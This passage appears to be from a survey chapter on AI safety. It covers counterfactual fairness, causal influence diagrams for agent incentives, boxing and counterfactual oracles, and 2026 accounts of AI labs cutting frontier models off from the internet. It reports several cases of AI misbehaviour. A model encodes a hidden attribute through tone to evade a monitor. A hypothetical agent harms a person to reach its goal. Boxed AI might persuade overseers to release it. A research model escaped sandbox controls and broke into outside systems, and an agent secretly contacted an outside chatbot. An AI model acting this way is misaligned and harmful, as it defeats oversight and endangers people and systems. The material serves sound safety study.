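The conclusion depends on how race affects scores. If race lowered every score in one group by exactly 10 points, the college could satisfy counterfactual fairness without a lottery by setting that group's threshold 10 points lower. Level 3 relies on this kind of assumption. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such uniform effects unlikely, because race probably affects different people's scores in different ways.

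Adding a variable that race does not affect may not help much. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and age had no causal connection to race, a fair policy could select by age but still not by test score. Estimating an applicant's knowledge first does not help either, because the estimate would be calculated from race and test score.

The researchers also prove more generally that, under fairly mild conditions and for almost every possible population, a counterfactually fair policy has an alternative that every decision maker in a broad class would prefer. These decision makers can disagree about how much diversity matters, but they agree on which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank applicants within each group. The class excludes anyone who values the fairness rule for its own sake. The efficient alternatives may also set different admission thresholds for different races,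 which some people would reject on principle.

Silva replies that counterfactual fairness is meant for predictions, and that a college can consider other aims when it turns predictions into decisions. It could predict each applicant's grades fairly and then reserve some places for disadvantaged students. This answers part of the criticism, because the final decisions would not have to satisfy the rule. But the argument for the lottery also applies to predicted grades. If any score could have been any other score in the counterfactual world, a fair prediction based on race and test score would have to be the same for everyone, and the college would have nothing to rank applicants by.

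### Accuracy in an unbiased population

Anthis and Veitch question whether the accuracy lost to counterfactual fairness should be measured on the available data. If those data are biased, a predictor that is less accurate on them may be more accurate in a population without the bias.

Under certain conditions, the best counterfactually fair predictor is provably also the most accurate predictor in the unbiased population. This holds when the protected attribute and the outcome appear related only because both affected who entered the dataset, provided the outcome is equally common in the biased and unbiased populations. It also holds when selection into the dataset depended on the attribute and the predictor's inputs, as when a bank has repayment records only for people who chose to borrow from it.

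The proof also requires that some part of the input be unaffected by the attribute and that, once the attribute is known, this part contain all the information the input offers about the outcome. The red car example fails this condition because the car's colour mixes the effects of race and temperament.

To test the idea, Anthis and Veitch added an artificial protected attribute to a standard dataset on income. They then introduced three kinds of bias and trained an ordinary predictor and a fair one on each biased version. The table shows how often the predictions were correct.

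| Bias in the training data | Ordinary, biased data | Fair, biased data | Ordinary, unbiased data | Fair, unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes recorded wrongly | 82.8% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 82.0% |
| Selection by outcome | 87.7% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 86.6% |
| Selection by inputs | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

When outcomes were recorded wrongly, counterfactual fairness appeared to lower accuracy by almost six percentage points but actually raised it by nearly two in the unbiased population. The fair predictor was still well below the 86.7% accuracy of a model trained on unbiased data. The largest gain came with this kind of bias, which the theorem does not cover. When selection depended on the inputs, fairness made almost no difference to accuracy.

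The objective differs between the biased and unbiased data, so these results do not mean that the value of information can be negative. They also depend on the researchers having created the bias themselves. In a real dataset, a gap between groups might come from faulty records, real disadvantage, or both. If real disadvantage affects the outcome, it will affect the unbiased population too, and the excess risk that Zhou and colleagues describe will remain.

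### Whether the rule reduces to equal rates

Counterfactual fairness would be much easier to check if it amounted to a simple comparison between groups. The obvious candidate is demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in each group. For yes-or-no loan decisions, this means equal approval rates.

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that the two rules are basically equivalent. One half of their argument holds in a common setting, where the background variables are independent of race and the predictor depends only on them. Its predictions must then have the same distribution in each racial group. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves a similar result for a well-known case of possible sex discrimination in university admissions, assuming no hidden factor affects both department choice and admission.

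Rosenblatt and Witter also claim that a trivial modification can make any predictor with demographic parity counterfactually fair. Their proof treats the prediction itself as the background variable. A predictor that outputs this variable does not change when race changes, so it meets the definition. Silva objects that labelling a number a background variable does not make it a real cause of someone's test score.

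In Silva's counterexample, test scores follow a bell curve in each group, and a college rates applicants by how many standard deviations they are above or below their own group's average. The ratings have the same distribution in both groups, so they satisfy demographic parity. But this does not establish whether an applicant rated +1 would also have been rated +1 in the other group.

The answer depends on ρ, the correlation between the scores people would get as members of each group. If ρ is 1, the applicant's rating would be the same in either group, and the rule is counterfactually fair. If ρ is 0.5, the applicant's counterfactual rating would average only +0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.87. No experiment can measure ρ, because nobody can take the test as a member of both groups. The same predictor could therefore be fair in one world and unfair in another that produces exactly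 the same data.

Silva is right that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that their proof lets them choose the causal model, which makes it much weaker than their title suggests. But the half of their claim that holds is useful as a test, because when the background variables are independent of race, unequal predictions across groups show that a predictor is not counterfactually fair.

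Their experiment also tested a simpler method, which takes an applicant at, say, the 70th percentile of predictions for their own group and gives them the 70th percentile prediction for the whole population. On the law school data, this method achieved demographic parity without a causal model, and its error was 0.921, compared with 0.936 for the Level 2 predictor. A school that only wants equal distributions of predictions across groups may have little reason to use the more complicated method.

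Anthis and Veitch show that the right comparison between groups depends on the source of the bias:

- When race affects how accurately outcomes are recorded, counterfactual fairness corresponds to demographic parity.
- When race and the outcome affect who enters the data, it corresponds to equalized odds, which requires equal prediction rates among people with the same outcome.
- When race and the inputs affect who enters the data, it corresponds to calibration, which requires the same prediction to be equally reliable for each group.

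In their simulations, the fair predictor came within 0.004 of satisfying the matching measure and missed the others by 0.08 to 0.82. These equivalences assume that different effects of race do not cancel out exactly. Silva's counterexample relies on such a cancellation.

Researchers are still working out how counterfactual fairness relates to group fairness. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity among people who share a value of a background variable. Developers can then use existing statistical methods if they can recover that variable from the data. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) studies image models and treats the link between individual and group fairness as depending on whether the causal graph contains an additional variable.

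### When the causal graph is uncertain

All of these methods need a causal graph, and data alone rarely determine one, because several graphs may fit the same data equally well. If schooling and income rise together, for example, the correlation does not show which affects the other.

In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022), Zuo, Wei and colleagues offer a partial solution. They sort variables by whether they descend from the protected attribute in all, some or none of the causal graphs consistent with what is known. A cautious developer uses only the variables that descend from it in none of these graphs. Adding some of the uncertain variables may improve accuracy but risks violating fairness.

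If the protected attribute has no causes among the other variables, as is plausible for sex, each of those variables is either definitely its descendant or definitely not. Knowing the descendants may be enough for Level 1, but Levels 2 and 3 also need equations that describe how strongly the attribute affects each variable.

The method also assumes no hidden common causes and no selection bias. Selection matters in the law school survey because it covered only people already admitted to law school. Suppose prejudice lowers one racial group's test scores, and schools admit only applicants with high scores. Admitted students from that group will tend to have more knowledge than other students with the same scores. Race and knowledge will then be related among admitted students, even if they are unrelated in the general population.

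Some assumptions would remain untestable even with perfect experiments. Silva compares a model in which race shifts everyone's score by the same amount with one in which each person's random variation also changes with race. The two models can produce identical experimental results but imply different counterfactual outcomes for a particular person. Kusner and colleagues accept this problem and describe the untestable parts of a causal model as conjectures that researchers should revise as new evidence appears.

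A developer can at least check whether the choice of causal graph matters. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes two measures: the share of negative decisions that become positive when the protected attribute changes, and the share of positive decisions that become negative. If both shares are close to zero under every plausible graph, uncertainty about the graph does little harm. If they are large under some graphs and small under others, the claim of fairness depends on an assumption that the developer cannot verify from the data.

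### What it means to have been of another race

Even a correct graph leaves open what it means to change someone's race. Anthis and Veitch give the example of Bob, a Black defendant whom a court has assessed as likely to reoffend. In the counterfactual world, Bob could have been born to white parents, or his own parents could have been born to white parents. He could have grown up in the same mostly Black neighbourhood or in a mostly white one. Each version could give him a different education, job and arrest record, and so a different prediction. Anthis and Veitch do not try to settle which is right.

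Some critics conclude that race cannot be a cause, because no one could change a person's race and leave the rest of their life the same. Kusner and colleagues consider this conclusion counterproductive. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many more specific changes, which might be possible individually even if not all together. This makes it reasonable to say that race affects people's lives, but a developer still has to decide which changes to include.

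Kusner and colleagues also modelled 38,609 police stops of men in New York City in 2014, of which 5,659 led to arrests. They assumed that arrests depended on race and on a single unobserved trait, which they called criminality. They estimated that there would have been 3,722 arrests if every man had been white and 6,439 if every man had been Black Hispanic. They did not claim that the model had a solid theoretical basis, and different assumptions about what race affects could have produced quite different estimates.

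A developer must also decide which effects of an attribute are unfair. In the Berkeley admissions case, women tended to apply to more competitive courses, which could explain their lower overall admission rate even without discrimination within any course. If women chose their courses freely, a university might reasonably let that choice affect predictions. If discrimination shaped the choice, the university might want to correct for it. Kusner and colleagues offer a path-dependent version of their rule, which requires someone to specify which effects are unfair and blocks only those.

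The counterfactual is clearest when it concerns how a decision maker perceives someone. Nilforoshan and colleagues give the example of changing the name on a job application, and Hoffstedde's team did the same in the hiring study. This kind of change is easy to define and test, but it captures only part of an attribute's effect. Replacing a woman's name with a man's leaves in place any influence that gender had on the education and work experience listed on the application.

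## When a system has an incentive to use information

Counterfactual fairness is a property of a finished predictor, but a developer who is still choosing the inputs needs to know whether training on them will favour predictors that depend on the protected attribute. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to work this out before training, using a diagram of what the system observes, what it decides and what counts as success.

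### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Chance nodes are facts about the world, decision nodes are choices the system makes, and utility nodes are the quantities it tries to maximise. An arrow from a variable into a decision node is an information link, meaning the system can observe that variable when it decides. Withholding an input amounts to deleting an information link. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses these diagrams to study how to get a model to report what it knows.

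In one of the 2021 paper's two main examples, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. Among these hypothetical applicants, race affects which high school a student attended, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grade. Gender affects none of these. The model observes gender and high school but not race. The diagram contains three chains:

- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
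- high school → predicted grade → accuracy
- gender → predicted grade → accuracy

The predicted grade is the decision and accuracy is the utility. The two information links are the arrows into the predicted grade.

A policy is a rule for turning observations into decisions. An optimal policy is one with the highest possible expected utility.

### Testing for value of information

The diagram can show that a variable has no value of information, meaning that the best decision would do no better with it than without it. The test has three steps:

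1. Add an information link from the variable to the decision, if there isn't one already.
2. Mark the decision and all its other observations as known.
3. Look for an open path from the variable to a utility that the decision affects, following arrows in either direction.

If there is no open path, the variable has no value of information. Two rules determine whether a path is open:

- A known variable blocks a path if the arrows pass straight through it, or if it is a common cause of its two neighbours on the path. This is why the estimated walking distance was useless to a system that already had the step count.
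- A variable where two arrows meet head to head blocks a path unless the system knows that variable or one of its descendants. Talent and luck may be unrelated in general, but if someone has won a competition, learning that they were lucky makes great talent less likely.

The test does not apply to variables that the decision affects, because a decision cannot depend on its own consequences.

In the grade example, two paths lead from gender to accuracy. One runs through the predicted grade, which is known and therefore blocks it. The other goes from gender to the predicted grade, back to high school, and on through education and grade. Two arrows meet head to head at the predicted grade, so knowing it does not block this path. But the high school is also known, and it blocks the path because it is a common cause of the predicted grade and education. Gender therefore has no value. High school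 has an open path through education and grade, so it may be valuable, depending on numbers that the diagram does not contain. Everitt and colleagues prove that no test based on the diagram alone could rule out more variables than this test does.

### Testing for a response incentive

A variable has a response incentive when, under every optimal policy, the system's decision responds to changes in that variable. The system does not have to observe the variable directly, because it can respond to the variable's effects.

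The test first deletes the information link from every observation that has no value of information, since the best policy doesn't need that observation. The diagram allows a response incentive if and only if a chain of arrows still leads from the variable to the decision.

In the grade example, the first step deletes the link from gender. The chain from race through high school to the predicted grade remains, so there can be a response incentive on race but not on gender.

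Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when that attribute has a response incentive. Kusner's team had shown that a predictor is fair in this sense if it uses only variables the attribute does not affect. In the grade-prediction example, that condition does not establish fairness for either race or gender, but the incentive test distinguishes the two. A predictor could treat men and women differently, but it would gain nothing from it. If high school helps to predict grades, a predictor that does not respond to race cannot be optimal.

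Hiding each student's high school from the model breaks the chain from race to the decision, which removes the response incentive. It also makes the model's predictions less accurate, as an invented example shows. Suppose grades average 3.4 at one school and 3.0 at another. Two racial groups are equally large, and 80% of the first group but 20% of the second attend the school with higher grades. The table shows how much squared error each restriction adds, compared with a model that has access to the school.

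| What the model observes | Best predictions | Added squared error | Value of also observing race | Response incentive on race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 3.4 or 3.0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Neither high school nor race | 3.2 for everyone | 0.04 | 0.0144 | No |
| Race | 3.32 or 3.08 | 0.0256 | Already observed | Yes |

When the model's inputs include the student's high school, race has no value of information because it reveals nothing more about the grade. But the prediction still responds to race, since the same student might have attended the other school if their race had been different. When the inputs leave out the school, the path from race to the grade is open, so adding race would improve the predictions. The predictions cannot respond to race in this case, because the inputs include neither race nor anything race affects.

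So hiding the high school makes race more useful to the model. The restriction works only if the model has no other way to learn an applicant's race. If the application form also includes a postcode, and the designer forgot that race affects where people live, the model can use the postcode to recover some of the value of knowing race. In the 2019 paper with the fitness tracker, Everitt and colleagues warn that a system may infer a valuable variable it cannot observe, or find a way to observe it directly, like a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards.

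### When responding to an attribute is unfair

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule that combines the two tests. Under this rule, a system has an incentive to be unfair only if the protected attribute has both value of information and a response incentive. The grade predictor that observes a student's high school would pass, because it uses the school to estimate the quality of the student's education and has no incentive to infer race.

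The case for this rule is that a decision maker can use the same input for different purposes. The 2019 paper describes two hypothetical universities that both consider which department an applicant chose. One wants to fill the right number of places in each department, and the other secretly wants to change the balance of men and women. Gender affects admission through department choice at both, but only the second university has a reason to infer gender. The rule won't satisfy someone who thinks unequal schooling should not affect admissions at all. Applying it also requires knowing the decision maker's objective, which is easier for a developer training a model than for an outsider judging a university.

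Value of information also helps explain why deleting an attribute can create unfairness, as in the red car example. In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) study predictors whose best prediction is the average outcome for people with the same inputs. They prove that such a predictor can have an incentive to widen the gap between groups only if it cannot observe the protected attribute and that attribute would have value of information.

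In their example, a model uses an early music test to predict who will pass a final exam. Men and women are equally talented and pass the final at the same rate, but the early test fails 10% of talented women and no talented men. Without gender as an input, the model gives women an average chance of passing the final of 48% and men 52%. Including gender makes the averages equal. Women who failed the early test get a 14% chance instead of 10%, because the model can allow for the test's bias. Women who passed it get 90.3% instead of 90.5%, which some of them might reasonably resent.

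This remedy may fail if the model has to give a yes-or-no answer. In another of the paper's examples, 51% of maths graduates and 49% of statistics graduates pass a hiring test. A model that has to predict "pass" or "fail" does best by predicting that every maths graduate will pass and every statistics graduate will fail. If 80% of men and 20% of women studied maths, the gap between men's and women's pass rates is 1.2 percentage points in the real results but 60 points in the predictions.

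### Responding to a variable and controlling it

A system may also have an incentive to control a variable, meaning it can gain utility by influencing that variable through its decision. The diagram allows such an incentive when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to a utility.

Carey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well on a test. The lecturer knows how many graduate students are in the class and should take this into account, but cannot change it. By contrast, the decision affects attendance, which affects test results, but the lecturer cannot observe attendance before deciding.

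Hiding a variable from a system can remove the incentive to respond to it but not the incentive to control it, because the test for control does not depend on information links. In the 2021 paper's other main example, a system recommends posts to maximise clicks, and the posts affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect the user's clicks. Hiding those opinions from the system might make manipulation less precise, but the system could still gain by showing posts that tend to make people's clicks more predictable. Everitt and colleagues suggest changing the objective instead, so that the system is rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions.

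The same problem affects a system that answers questions and earns reward for being right. The 2019 paper gives the example of a respected system that predicts a company's bankruptcy. Investors might believe the prediction and withdraw their money, causing the bankruptcy. The system's answer can affect the world in ways that change its reward, so it has an incentive to influence the world. Hiding information about the company would make the system's forecasts worse without removing this incentive. Some designs for question-answering AI systems, known as oracles, remove it by never rewarding an answer that anyone has read.

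Sometimes a designer wants a system to respond to a variable without trying to control it. For example, an AI system should respond to its shutdown button but not try to stop people from pressing it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a training objective that separates responding from controlling. In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. Hiding the person's position from the agent would not prevent this, because the plan works without observing it.

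The alternative objective calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

### What the diagram leaves out

These results depend on having the right diagram. Designers often know part of it, because they choose the system's inputs and objective, but the arrows between facts about the world raise the same difficulties as in counterfactual fairness. Carey and colleagues also warn that a system with no incentive to control one variable may behave as if it had one, because it has an incentive to control a closely related variable that serves as a proxy.

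The diagram also does not show how strong an incentive is, so it is better at ruling out problems than at finding them. Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random models in which the diagram allowed an incentive to widen the gap between groups. The best predictor widened the gap by more than 0.01 in 16% of them, and in 20% when predictors had to choose a single answer.

### Tests on trained systems

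A system may change something even when it has no incentive to control it. Farquhar and colleagues trained simulated recommenders with and without an incentive to change users' preferences. Removing the incentive slowed but did not stop the drift in preferences, and it did not meaningfully reduce accuracy. Users in the simulation became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) also points out that the formal definition of a control incentive excludes accidental side effects.

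Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of hidden information in *MONA*, training versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to review loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the first step. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

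Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the first step for what happens in the second, which creates an incentive to control the information the second step receives. The model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, and almost never triggered the monitor. When the researchers changed the nationality on applications, the model's accuracy fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality.

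MONA, the alternative training method, rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. The influence diagram shows that this removes the incentive to control later steps. Consistent with this, changing the nationality did not affect the trained model's decisions. Its score was close to the best possible without using nationality, but lower than the ordinary model's.

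The protection disappeared when the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the results of a fixed model's loan decisions. This change created an incentive for the first step to influence that model, and nationality again leaked through the tone of the summary.

The theory describes optimal policies, and trained systems may not be optimal. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, gave learners a simple prediction task in which a deliberately bad guess made later predictions easier. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. When the researchers added an outer loop that repeatedly copied the most successful learners, many began to exploit it, although the measure of performance had not changed. A developer who tests a system under one training method could therefore miss an incentive that the system would act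 on under another.

Language models may also fail to collect useful information. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models in March and April 2025, from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. Most took too few measurements, even though they could estimate heights well when that was their only task.

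Some newer models come much closer to the optimal policy. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether models would pay to learn a safety fact that helped another agent. A model that bought the fact paid a cost k and gave up a separate reward of 0.35, so buying benefited it only if its share of the team's reward was above 0.35 + k. Across nine costs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched to buying within 0.013 of this threshold on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 switched within 0.030, but it also bought the fact in 46% of the cases where doing so reduced its own reward.

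Anthropic's Fable 5 did so in 98% of those cases, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and put protecting the other agent first. In a version of the game where both agents made their own choices, Fable 5 had almost stopped buying information at a cost of 0.15, even though both agents would have scored higher by buying it at any cost below 0.30. A diagram with the assigned reward as its utility would have predicted Sol's behaviour well and Fable 5's badly.

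## Boxes that keep information away from an AI

Deleting an input works best when a designer knows which variable to worry about. This is hard to know in advance with a very capable system, because almost any fact about the human world might help it do harm. Boxing therefore limits whole channels between the system and the world, in either direction.

Output restrictions limit a system's actions and messages. An oracle, for instance, can only answer questions, and a low-bandwidth oracle can give only very short answers. If its limit is 10 bits, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible answers, however much it knows. Input restrictions limit what the system can learn about its designers, its surroundings or the people who read its answers. A single measure can do both. Unplugging a network cable stops a system from sending messages and from looking things up.

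### A simulated world with no outside information

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed developing advanced AI systems inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak out. Researchers could watch the systems act freely there, in many environments, before deciding whether to give them access to the real world. Chalmers called this ideal the "leakproof singularity", after the hypothetical point at which AI systems begin to design ever more intelligent successors.

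The proposal starts by limiting what gets out, but it soon has to restrict incoming information too. Researchers must observe the systems to learn anything from them, and they also decide whether to release them. A system that understood human psychology well enough could persuade the researchers to release it. Chalmers concluded that designers "must also prevent information from leaking in". They should not talk to the systems or give them human texts to read, and they should keep the simulated world as free of oddities as possible, because any oddity is evidence about whoever built it.

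Chalmers did not think anyone could fully achieve this. People would have to design the simulated world, so it would always reveal something about them. He called the ideal unattainable for systems far more intelligent than humans, but thought the approach was more promising for earlier systems and almost certainly safer than giving them physical bodies.

Simulating a physical world in detail would also take enormous computing power, and the systems inside could run only as fast as the simulation allowed. Chalmers suggested a less demanding version with simple physics, in which the AI systems run as separate programs, as characters do in many virtual worlds. This would also hide the systems' own workings from them. An AI that examined its simulated body would find no brain there, and might conclude that minds are not physical. Chalmers also argued that if the systems were conscious, switching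 off the simulation would be a form of genocide, so researchers who disliked what they saw might have to keep it running in isolation.

Today's language models fail Chalmers's conditions from the start, because they learn from human texts in pretraining.

### Resetting and stunting

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom consider less drastic measures for oracles in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They use the term "epistemic capability control" for limits on what a system can find out. One such measure is to reset the oracle to its starting state after every answer, so it can't build up knowledge about its questioners or carry a plan from one answer to the next.

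Suppose each question contains at most k bits of information about the people asking. Over n questions, an oracle with a memory could collect up to nk bits. If it is reset after each answer, it never has more than k bits beyond what it knew at the start. For a language model, that starting knowledge is the larger problem. Many chat systems already begin each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, but they keep everything they learned about people in training. Resetting also makes an oracle less convenient, because anyone with a follow-up question has to repeat the relevant parts of the earlier exchange, which gives back some of the information the reset removed.

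In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the broader term "stunting" for limiting a system's intellectual abilities or its access to information. For example, a designer could run the system on slow hardware or give it very little data. A limit on intelligence may not last, because a more capable successor could extract from the same data what the first system missed.

Bostrom also describes the dilemma that a lightly stunted system may still be dangerous, while a heavily stunted one is just ordinary software. Designers may not be able to tell where the danger begins, because they have to guess what a system much more intelligent than themselves could work out. Even the system's own code contains some evidence about the people who wrote it.

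### How much a little data can reveal

The best-known argument for that warning is a short story, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). In its world, the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, some stars brighten and others dim. Seen from Earth, one star changes every second, always by a factor of exactly 256, and people realise that they are receiving a binary message. Nearly all of the world's brainpower goes into decoding it. It turns out that the whole human world is a simulation and the senders live outside it. The humans are therefore in the position of a boxed AI, with very little data about the world outside.

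The argument behind the story has five steps:

1. Data support more conclusions than people usually draw from them. Einstein used evidence more efficiently than other physicists, but still very inefficiently compared with what is possible.
2. A reasoner with more intelligence, and more time to think about each observation, can get closer to that limit.
3. The laws of a world affect even ordinary scenes in it, so a few pictures contain evidence about those laws.
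4. A superintelligent AI could have as large an advantage over its makers as the humans in the story have over the senders.
5. Such an AI could therefore learn much more about our world from a little data than its makers would expect.

A summary reposted in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* suggests that a huge team of physicists and cryptographers could deduce something like Galileo's account of gravity from one or two frames of a picture. Yudkowsky goes further and argues that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple.

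The first step is plausible. An uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, takes up about 7.4 million bits. Most of them are redundant, but 33 bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion. A designer who relied on a small quantity of data for safety would have to limit it to tens of bits, and a few frames would be far too many.

The third step is weaker, because no one can learn a fact from data that carry no information about it. Suppose the camera records the apple's height in three frames. Any three heights are consistent with some constant acceleration, so these measurements cannot confirm that the acceleration is constant, though a fourth could.

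The same reasoning applies to the choice between Einstein's theory of gravity and Newton's. A reasoner should update the odds between them as follows:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the frames if Einstein is right / probability of the frames if Newton is right)

Over a fall of one metre, the two theories' predictions differ by at most about a billionth of a metre, while one pixel of a webcam image might cover a millimetre. Both theories therefore make the frames equally probable, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however intelligent the AI is.

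Yudkowsky's claim passes this test because it is only that the AI would be considering general relativity as one hypothesis, perhaps without preferring it to Newton's theory. But general relativity would then come mostly from the AI's ability to invent hypotheses. The AI could tell which hypotheses were simple, but it could not tell from the frames which were true.

Facts about people are even harder to infer from physics. Creatures with very different minds could evolve under the same gravity, so the motion of an apple reveals almost nothing about how to persuade a human. A real webcam picture would probably reveal more, because it might show a room built for human bodies or a fruit label with writing on it. The content of the data therefore matters more than the quantity. The senders in the story chose to transmit information about their own world, which Chalmers's designers would avoid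 doing.

Even a perfect box would not guarantee safety. A system with no information about a fact can still guess it correctly, as the system that observed nothing often did in the earlier guessing game. Chalmers points out that a superintelligent system with no evidence of designers might still make plans based on the possibility that it had designers.

Real systems receive far more data than the humans in the story. Even the language model with the 1913 cutoff learned from a vast written record of how people think and behave, so it doesn't need to deduce human psychology from a few frames.

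### What an isolated system can still do

Developers supply that record because it makes their models useful. The inequality that protects people from an isolated system also limits what the system can do for them, because its output can't carry information about our world unless its input does. If users asked which of two drugs works better, the system could only guess. They could describe the drugs, the patients and the relevant chemistry, but each description would let in some of the information that the box was supposed to keep out.

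Some problems need very little outside information. The answer to a mathematical question follows from the question and the rules of mathematics, and a computer can check a formal proof without trusting the system that wrote it. Board games are similar. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, became stronger than the best earlier programs at chess, Go and shogi, although it started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Its isolation from human knowledge did not hurt its chess, but left it unable to answer questions about anything else.

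Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom regard narrow technical oracles as relatively safe, if people can verify that they really are narrow. This condition is as demanding as the "knowledge-limited" claim in a safety case, because both cover whatever the system could infer. Technical material can also contain much information about people. Comments in computer programs, for example, might explain what the programmers were trying to do and who asked for it. Some researchers would therefore remove only the material from which an AI could build models of people, and keep the rest of science and engineering.

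### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Another approach is to leave the knowledge in place and make it irrelevant to the system's reward. Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, a design from 2017, answers each question as if nobody will ever read the answer. It works in four steps:

1. The oracle gives its answer.
2. A random process decides whether to hide the answer. This happens rarely, perhaps 1% of the time.
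3. If the process hides the answer, nobody reads it. A computer later compares it with what actually happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. Otherwise, people read the answer and use it, and the oracle gets the same reward, such as zero, whatever the answer was.

The expected reward for an answer is then:

expected reward = (chance that the answer is hidden) × (expected score if it is hidden)

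The oracle cannot change the chance that its answer will be hidden, so it does best by giving the answer that would score highest if nobody read it. An unread answer cannot influence anyone, so the oracle gains nothing from manipulation.

In the earlier example, a trusted system predicts whether a company will go bankrupt. The invented numbers below show how often each prediction would be right.

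| Prediction | Right if investors read it | Right if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| The company will fail | 95% | 30% |
| The company will survive | 80% | 70% |

An ordinary oracle, which is rewarded for predictions that people have read, does best by predicting that a company will fail, because investors then withdraw their money and the company fails 95% of the time. A counterfactual oracle does best by predicting survival, because the company would survive 70% of the time without a published prediction. When investors read this prediction, it reassures them, and the company survives 80% of the time.

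The counterfactual oracle may predict that people will probably read its answer, but it can't use this to earn more reward, because its reward never depends on what readers do. However, it must not be able to tell whether people will read this particular answer. If it could tell that they would, every possible answer would earn the same reward, and it would have no reason to choose the accurate one over a harmful one. This is why the random choice comes after the answer. Ordinary safety tests have a similar weakness if a model has evaluation awareness, meaning it can recognise a test.

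The design has drawbacks. If the process hides 1% of answers, the oracle can learn from only about one question in 100. Hiding more would speed up learning but leave people with fewer answers to use. A computer must also be able to score the answers without human help, which suits questions about share prices and rainfall better than requests for advice. Finally, the oracle predicts a world in which nobody has seen its prediction. Its forecast of flood deaths would not account for people who moved to safety because of the forecast, although it could still be a very useful warning.

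Armstrong argues that this kind of oracle would still have an incentive to give helpful answers, and would not manipulate its users into releasing it, even under pessimistic assumptions. But the argument is about a system that pursues the reward its designers specified, and trained systems do not always do so. Fable 5, for example, accepted a lower score in exchange for safety information.

### Training and testing without the live internet

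In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both cut models off from the live internet in response to incidents in their own research. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, linked OpenAI's decision to a series of incidents. The most serious, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", took place in July, when an unreleased research model got past the controls that kept it off the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation. It broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

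According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, the company keeps its frontier models in sandboxes during research, which limit the files, tools and networks a model can reach, and trains them with no internet connection. A Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives OpenAI's three reasons for being stricter at this stage than later. Models in training have not finished their safety training and reviews. Researchers sometimes run them on a much larger scale than customers do, as with the 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Training also involves a vast number of actions that no person checks individually.

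Another incident, on 20 September, showed that a model may look for information its developers have cut off. An agent working on a training task that involved searching for information managed to send a question to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and strengthened the barriers. It can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

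Cutting the connection did not remove the agent's reason to use it. If a task rewards correct answers, outside help benefits the agent even when it isn't allowed, so the protection depends entirely on the barrier.

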